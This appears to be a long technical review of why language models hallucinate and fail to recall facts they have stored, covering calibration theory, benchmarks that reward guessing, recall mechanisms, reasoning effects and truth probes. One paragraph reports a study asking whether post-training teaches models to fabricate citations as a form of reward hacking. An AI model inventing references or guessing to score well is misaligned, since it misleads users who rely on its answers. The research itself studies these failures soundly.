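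The errors come from people whose birthdays the text never gives. The 20 million people whose birthdays appear once are used only to estimate how often people whose birthdays are missing come up, and the bound would be the same even if the model memorised all 20 million dates. A larger model would not help, since the missing dates are not in the text. The bound is not much too low, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that would err on at most 20.1% of the questions in this example. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown something similar for a simpler version of the theory, with an algorithm that memorises all the facts in its data and mixes them with random unseen statements.

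The theorem assumes that the training text is accurate, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same things the text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, but a model that isn't calibrated can make fewer errors.

### A model that may decline need not err

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". By their measure this system is badly calibrated, because it declines far more often than the writers of ordinary text do. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, and does not make errors inevitable for a chatbot. Post-training can teach a model to decline,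 but this makes it less well calibrated in this sense. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the post-trained model's confidence matched its accuracy less well.

Another branch of theory supports the view that the errors come from matching the text rather than from writing new sentences. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a result about algorithms that see a growing list of strings from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. For a very broad class of possible languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. It can do so because it doesn't have to reproduce how often strings occur in the language, or even cover most of the language. The original algorithm sometimes kept to a vanishingly small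 part of it.

### Do real models behave this way?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data whose singleton rate they could control. Their simplest models learned film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and chose each item by looking only at the one before it. Such a model can combine parts of different facts if, say, the same co-star appears in several films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from almost nothing to about half. Small transformers trained on invented biographies also hallucinated more when more of the biographies appeared only once.

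The effect goes in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiments provide less evidence about its size. When the singleton rate is 100% and half of the statements are false, the bound can hold only if the model is badly calibrated, and calibration did worsen as singletons became more common. Miao and Kearns tested only the general pattern, and they found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models.

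The researchers also made calibration worse on purpose by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of T5-Small, one of the small transformers. The share of false statements in the biographies it wrote fell by roughly 40%, but when prompted for particular facts, it did slightly worse than a copy trained without the repetition. The repetition had apparently made it more likely to write about things it had learned well, without adding to what it had learned. The same treatment increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, which did better when the repetition came at the start of training.

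Real models can also be worse than the calibrated model in the theory, which would give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained were often confidently wrong.

A more basic objection is that unseen facts can have a pattern. BERT-large had some grounds for guessing that the composer Conti came from an Italian city. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which leaves a model almost no chance of saying something both new and correct. They add a middle group of statements that the training text makes plausible but does not settle. If a fraction $\gamma$ of what a model writes from this group is true, the model makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries per error, which is one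 if half are true and three if three-quarters are.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and scored them on results published after the models' original training data ended. Models made more correct discoveries when their new training data contained more facts that appeared only once. This complicates the advice to cut hallucination by removing or repeating rare facts, at least for scientific uses. The original argument still seems right for birthdays, which have hardly any pattern to find.

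### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does not, because developers optimise their models for tests on which declining to answer scores no better than a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave some.

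"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test questions include a confidence threshold $t$, with one point for a correct answer, none for declining, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should decline, because answering would lose it a point on average ($0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$). The paper recommends making this change in the main tests of ability, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guesses. It adds that letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search fails.

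The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to show that these incentives cause actual models to hallucinate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined whether post-training teaches models to invent references because invented references look well supported. It compared base and post-trained versions of the same open models on 900 questions. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the post-trained models but not in the base models.

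To separate ignorance from incentive, the study asked some questions that had real but obscure sources and others that had no correct source. A model is unlikely to know the source in either case, but the honest answer differs. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but this did not happen. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a product of the reward. A model might also supply references on request simply because it has learned to follow instructions. Settling the matter would require training models with different rewards, which the study did not do.

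### Errors in the text and facts that change

Training text contains many errors, and a model that imitates the text well will reproduce them. Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, a test published in 2022, around questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. Later models did better after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues credit with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Misconceptions are easier to correct than errors about birthdays, because the right answer is usually also in the training text and the model only has to favor it.

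Training text also contains conflicting claims. Suppose seven in ten passages about Einstein's schooldays say he was good at mathematics and three repeat the myth that he failed it. A model that predicts this text as well as possible gives the two versions probabilities of 70% and 30%. A program that always picks the most probable answer won't repeat the myth, but one that samples from these probabilities will repeat it about three times in ten. If seven in ten passages repeated the myth, it would become the more probable answer, because nothing in pretraining depends on which version is true. Phrasing a question like a post on a conspiracy forum also makes the answers common on such forums more probable.

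Some memorised answers were true when written but are now false. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV was elected in May. A model whose training text ended that January will name Francis as pope unless it can look up the answer. Low confidence might signal a wrong answer about an obscure birthday, but the model will be confident about Francis because its training text named him as pope a huge number of times. Training on newer text helps, but repetition strengthens a stored fact, and twelve years of passages about Francis may still outnumber the new ones. Even after this training, some models accept both the old answer and the new one.

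Some wrong answers come from a poor procedure rather than a gap or an error in the training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The answer can be worked out from the spelling, so the model does not need to have memorised it. But the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that generates a long passage of thinking before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

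### How often do models of 2026 get facts wrong?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a closed-book test that does penalise guessing. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), is designed to measure both what models can recall and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than correct ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

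Scores have improved greatly since then. The table shows results for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, taken from Artificial Analysis's September 2026 report and its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
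| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, but its correct and wrong answers increased by the same number, so its net score did not change. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on the current test, but still answers about one question in eight incorrectly. Version 1.1 of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the improvement.

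Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The lowest rate on the current test is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon. The next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards. A model that knows little can still score well on this measure if it declines to answer when it does not know.

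The hallucination rate can also mislead in the other direction, by rising when a model improves. In the table, Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it failed to get right, a rate of about 57%. If it learned the answers to the other nine, its rate would rise to 100% without any new errors. The share of wrong answers among all questions is a better guide to how often a user will get one. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company now counts both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its headline ranking of models, giving accuracy twice the weight. This is a step towards the change that Kalai and colleagues wanted.

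Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On the 1,000 short questions of Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The questions were hard by design, so these figures do not show how models handle everyday ones. In August 2026, the research group began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Because one added instruction nearly eliminated refusals, a refusal is poor evidence that a model has no answer to give.

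## Why do models fail to recall facts they have stored?

A wrong answer does not show that a fact is missing from a model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

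### How a transformer looks up a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces what happens inside a model when recall succeeds. It examines two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion weights). For each model, it uses about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as answering "Apple" to "Beats Music is owned by".

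In its early layers, mainly the feed-forward ones, the model first adds facts about Beats Music to the hidden state of the name's last token. This hidden state cannot depend on the words that come after it, so these are facts about the company in general. Geva and colleagues made such hidden states readable by converting them into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In GPT-2, switching off a run of early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token reduced the share of top tokens related to the subject by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

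Next, information from the words "is owned by" reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In the upper layers, attention then extracts the matching fact from the subject's hidden state and copies it to the last token. Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and by 35% to 45% when they blocked attention to the other words in earlier layers.

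The last step involves selecting the answer from many candidate tokens. For 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, read on its own. In the subject's hidden state just before that, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average.

### Several routes to one answer

Later work has kept this outline but complicated it. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the language model Pythia-2.8B reaches an answer by adding up several weak signals. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, raise the scores of things linked to the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others respond to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. If the first group adds 2 points each to Italy and Rome, and the second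 adds 1 point each to Italy and Spain, Italy scores highest with 3 points, although each group raised another answer just as much.

Some of these signals are unrelated to the question. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one attention head raises the score of "basketball". A model could therefore store the right fact and still answer wrongly because another candidate scored higher. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, a 2026 paper on facts that change with the date, also found two contributions that add together, one through the subject's hidden state and the other directly from the date to the end of the prompt.

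A fact does not seem to have one fixed location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two models with about 8 billion weights prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the name's hidden state through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with values from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were not needed. Most facts needed more than one layer, often with gaps between them. Most could also be retrieved through a second set of layers, which was deeper and longer.

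Models also differ in which type of layer they rely on most to recall facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers matter more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. One of their three methods did not show this difference. They attribute this to the method not fully suppressing attention, and blocking attention more directly gave results that supported their conclusion.

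These experiments used prompts that the models could complete correctly or nearly correctly, so they show what a successful lookup involves but not which step fails when a model fails to recall a fact it has stored.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to measure how often this happens. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

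Two of the ten questions test what Calderon and colleagues call encoding, which is whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model reads the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and must continue it. In the other, it reads the opening and then answers a question about the bassist. Four more questions test knowledge without showing the model the article's opening. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two are reverse questions that name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four repeat these questions as multiple choice.

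Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models eight times, with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million answers. A question's grade is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

A model has stored a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The model always answers the storage questions without thinking, so that it cannot reason its way to the answer. The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts.

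| Model | Stored | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Stored but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Among models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

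Rare facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Rarity therefore seems to slow learning and also make stored facts harder to recall.

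Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them, but recall improved a great deal in Google's Gemma 3 family, which they use as evidence. Without thinking, the smallest model recalled only 6% of the facts it had stored, while the largest recalled 47%. Their conclusion rests on the share of all tested facts that were stored but not directly recalled, which rose from about 13% for the smallest model to 40% for the largest. That share can rise even as recall improves, because a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall.

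### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

The test has a looser standard for storing a fact than for knowing it. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two questions that give helpful context, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four bare questions. Suppose a model passes each bare question for 90% of its stored facts, and its failures on the four questions are independent. It would pass all four for only about 66% of those facts ($0.9^4$), so about a third of its stored facts would seem inaccessible.

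GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, both wordings of the reverse question for 74%, and all four questions for about 65%. Counting only the direct question therefore removes roughly half of the measured gap. The remaining failures still amount to about 16% of all the facts in the test, compared with fewer than 5% that GPT-5 had not stored.

The storage questions may also contain too many clues. The article openings average 116 words, and a capable model might infer some answers from them. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that are hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of them, so the openings do not give most of the answers away. But a larger model could infer more from the same clues. Pages about events after a model's training data ended would be a good control, because the model could get those facts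 right only by using the context.

When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, the exact figures changed, but the strongest models still stored nearly all the facts and failed to recall many. A second automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Eight answers per question were enough to estimate a model's overall pass rate to within about half a percentage point. The researchers also tried different ways of treating partly correct answers, and checked by hand the facts that the strongest models all got wrong on at least one question. Given these checks, noise and bad marking are unlikely to explain the results, but the checks do not remove the contrast between "any" and "all".

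Wording made no significant difference to overall scores in any of 104 comparisons. However, a model could get the same number of questions right with each wording while failing on different facts.

The marking method affects scores more in tests that require an exact match with a reference answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before some further training and incorrectly after it. In 77% of cases, the later answer had the wrong format or was too wordy for the automatic marker. Showing the model four examples of the expected kind of answer recovered 90% of the lost answers, so the model still stored most of these facts.

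### Why some facts work in only one direction

Berglund and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A, a problem called the reversal curse. A person who learns that Bobby Paterson was the bassist of Love and Money can usually name the bassist when given the band, or the band when given the bassist. For a model that predicts text from left to right, these are different tasks. If the band always comes first in the training text, the model is trained to predict Paterson from the band but not the reverse.

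The recall mechanism also supports this. The model answers the usual question by adding Paterson to the hidden state for "Love and Money", but to answer the reverse question it has to add the band to the hidden state for "Bobby Paterson". Text that mentions Paterson only at the end of a sentence does little to train the second step.

In WikiProfile, all but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer. With multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both kinds. When they had to produce the answer, models still did worse on reverse questions after Calderon and colleagues compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places, and when they included facts that the models had not stored.

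They take this as evidence that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A one-way link could produce the same result. In a telephone directory sorted by name, it is hard to find whose number you have but easy to check whether it belongs to one of four people. Multiple choice likewise gives the model four band names, so it can look up each band's bassist in the direction it learned. The storage questions cannot show which explanation is right, because both ask for the bassist. Some reversal failures may therefore occur because the model stored the link in only one direction.

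With thinking, GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. This fits either explanation, because a model could use its thinking to propose several bands and check each one.

### Models recognise facts before they can state them

The gap between recognising an answer and producing one also appears with ordinary questions, and it develops during training. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught 150 invented facts to eight open models, two sizes from each of four families. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After training on ten paraphrases of each fact, the models had to name the cure (generation) or judge whether a given substance was the cure (verification).

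In every family, the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points, their verification accuracy was well above the 50% expected from guessing, but they could generate almost none of the facts. This makes sense if the link between disease and cure is still weak. A verification question already contains the cure, so the model only has to choose between yes and no. To answer a generation question, it has to produce the cure from its whole vocabulary.

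Verification also lasted longer than generation when Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The researchers then replaced the cure in the training sentences with a new one, without stating that the old one was wrong. The models switched to naming the new cure, but accepted both when asked to verify each one.

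The models learned these facts after pretraining, from short and unusually clear sentences, so the process may differ on ordinary text. Davidson and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor verify the answers for the least documented events. They could often verify the answers for better documented events, and could both state and verify them for the best documented ones.

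Basketball scores from around 2013 fell in the middle. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice has the right score, Bob has a wrong one, and they ask the model about each score separately. If its two replies are independent, the model would accept only Alice's score about 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.88), only Bob's about 2%, both about 10% and neither about 18%.

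The commercial models also showed some signs of accepting both old and new answers. They were asked whether a song had held a certain place in the US singles chart in a given week. They were worse at rejecting the song that held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This could come from updating or from confusing very similar facts.

### Getting stuck on the first word

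A model that can recognise an answer might still fail to produce it because it starts its reply in the wrong way. Each token it writes limits what can sensibly follow, and with greedy decoding it cannot go back. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue, excluding answers that were only one token long. On three sets of English questions, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

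The cue worked best when the model had already ranked the correct first token highly. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked below 1,000th. Random first tokens made the answers worse, so the benefit did not come just from being given a first token.

Part of the benefit must come from information in the cue itself. If a question asks for an Austrian composer and the answer begins with "Moz", few names fit. Consistent with this, the gains were small in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the starts of right answers with the starts of wrong answers that were of the same type and equally likely under the model. The models continued the right starts more confidently, which suggests that they held some information about the answer.

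The models could rarely use this information without help. When Sok and colleagues had them try different first characters without the correct answer to guide them, accuracy improved little, because the models still ranked their own wrong starts higher. On most of the questions where the cue corrected an error, the models also answered correctly at least some of the time after reasoning in writing.

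### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking is obviously useful in a long calculation, but it is less clear why it should help a model remember who wrote a book. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose thinking can be switched on and off: two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. They tested the models on SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse.

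They measured the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, known as pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The advantage of thinking persisted up to 100 attempts and often widened, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled the score. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage should have faded as the number of attempts grew, because even a model that is right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more from thinking than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

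A model given a hundred attempts at a question may also get it right by guessing, for instance when the answer is a year. Thinking might therefore raise pass@k merely by making the guesses more varied. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think were right more consistently on the same question when they did so, which counts against this explanation. The Gemma 3 models, which have no such training and were told to reason step by step, more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent. More varied guesses may well be the main benefit of reasoning for these models.

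Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the content of the thinking matters. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its original thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so the repeated sentence produced most of the gain on a single attempt.

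Models likely fail to recall some stored facts because they can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Each extra token before the answer gives the model another pass through its layers. The model might also just perform better in thinking mode, so Gekhman and colleagues tried writing "Let me think." once instead of repeatedly. Repeating it worked better, which suggests that the extra computation helps. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler but declined beyond 4,000.

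Over many attempts, filler text fell well short of genuine thinking. The remaining benefit seems to come largely from related facts that the model writes down as it thinks. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and clearly outperformed filler text of the same length. The facts still helped, though less, when a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer.

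In one case, a model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered Birendra with thinking off when it was given only the facts about the first nine kings, but when filler text of the same length replaced those facts, it named the seventh king. The list may have helped the model recall the name, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest, but it also made the question easier, because the model only had to name the king who followed the ninth.

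The facts a model recalls while thinking may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a web search. On EntityQuestions, the model answered correctly 71% of the time when all the facts in its thinking were true and 32% of the time when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The false facts may have caused the wrong answers, or the same faulty recall may have caused both.

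Davidson and colleagues found that increasing the amount of thinking in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made no meaningful difference to how often the models could state share prices, scores and lottery numbers. This need not conflict with the other results, which mostly compare thinking with no thinking. More thinking did make OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements when verifying them.

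## Do a model's hidden states hold facts that its answers do not show?

The tests of recall described so far all require the model to write something, even if only yes or no. Another method looks for the fact in the model's hidden states instead. If a probe of those states can pick out "Volvo Buses" as the right answer while the model writes "BMW", the model seems to hold a fact that its answers do not show. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they compare their probes with different kinds of output.

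### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher runs labelled true and false statements through a model and saves a hidden state for each one. This is usually the hidden state of the last token, which can take in information from the whole statement. A linear probe gives every number in the hidden state $h$ a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

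$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. In the table below, which uses invented values, the true training statements average (3, 1) and the false ones average (1, 2). A simple way to set the weights is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives $w = (2, -1)$. Setting $b = -2.5$ gives the point halfway between the averages a probability of 50%.

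| Statement | Used for | Hidden state | Total | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | training | (3.5, 1) | 3.5 | 97% |
| Oslo is in Norway | training | (2.5, 1) | 1.5 | 82% |
| Lima is in Norway | training | (1, 1.5) | −2 | 12% |
| Oslo is in Peru | training | (1, 2.5) | −3 | 5% |
| Cairo is in Egypt | testing | (2.5, 1.5) | 1 | 73% |
| Cairo is in Chile | testing | (1.5, 2) | −1.5 | 18% |

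The probe classifies both test statements correctly, although its training data included no statements about Cairo. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the training labels most probable.

A hidden state in a Llama model with 8 billion weights has 4,096 numbers. With that many, a probe can usually fit a few hundred statements perfectly even if their true and false labels were assigned at random, so only its results on new statements are informative. Researchers often report these results as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

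The first truth probes date from 2022 and 2023. Burns and colleagues searched, without using labels, for a direction in the hidden states that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe was enough, and called the pattern a "geometry of truth". Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that Levinstein and Herrmann soon repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and found that the probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy when the test statements contained a "not".

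### What else could a probe pick up?

A probe might succeed on new statements by using patterns in the words rather than anything the model learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Four types of probe trained on the resulting hidden states scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals. With the real weights, all four scored 1.0. The probes therefore detect something the model learned in training, but it could be something other than truth.

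A direction that seems to track correctness may only track whether an answer is present. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding a direction for correctness from 50 science questions. The first subtracted the hidden state for a question with no answer from the hidden state for the same question with its correct answer. The resulting direction was very consistent across questions, but for the small model Gemma-2-2B it picked the right option only 27.6% of the time, when guessing among four options would give 25%. It mostly recorded that some answer followed the question. The second method subtracted the hidden states for wrong answers from those for correct answers, and its accuracy was 66.5%.

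A probe may also be detecting the model's confidence in its own answer. The model computes its output from its hidden states, so a probe on a late layer will almost certainly pick up some of the same information. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the raw probe signal on average across 14 models. A probe therefore shows hidden knowledge only if it does better than the model's outputs by more than its extra training can explain.

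### Ranking the answers to one question

*Inside-Out*, the study by Gekhman and colleagues that introduced the pairwise score described earlier, makes this comparison directly. With $A$ for the correct answers to a question, $W$ for the plausible wrong ones and $S$ for the method of scoring answers, that score is:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(w)\right]$$

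The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. External methods may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods may also use its hidden states. To show hidden knowledge, an internal method must have a higher average $K$ than every external one, by a margin too large to be chance.

The study tested three external methods. One used the probability that the model would write the answer, another adjusted this probability for the answer's length, and the third asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and used the probability of "True". The internal method was a linear probe. The next table shows how each method scored six answers to the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, using Gemma-2-9B. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

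| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
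| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ is 3/8. The probe orders every pair correctly, so its $K$ is 1. This meets the definition of knowledge, which compares answers, even though the probe gives all six a probability below 50% and would have rejected them all if used to judge them one at a time.

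The full study used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact that are hard to guess: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They added the reference answer if it was missing from the sample, and used another language model to mark each answer as right or wrong. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model being tested could answer, and paired that model's correct answer with a wrong one sampled from it.

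The probe beat all three external methods for every model and every kind of fact. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. The best external method was always to ask the model to judge each answer, and this worked especially well for Llama. So another prompt can recover part of what a model fails to write, without a probe.

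### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

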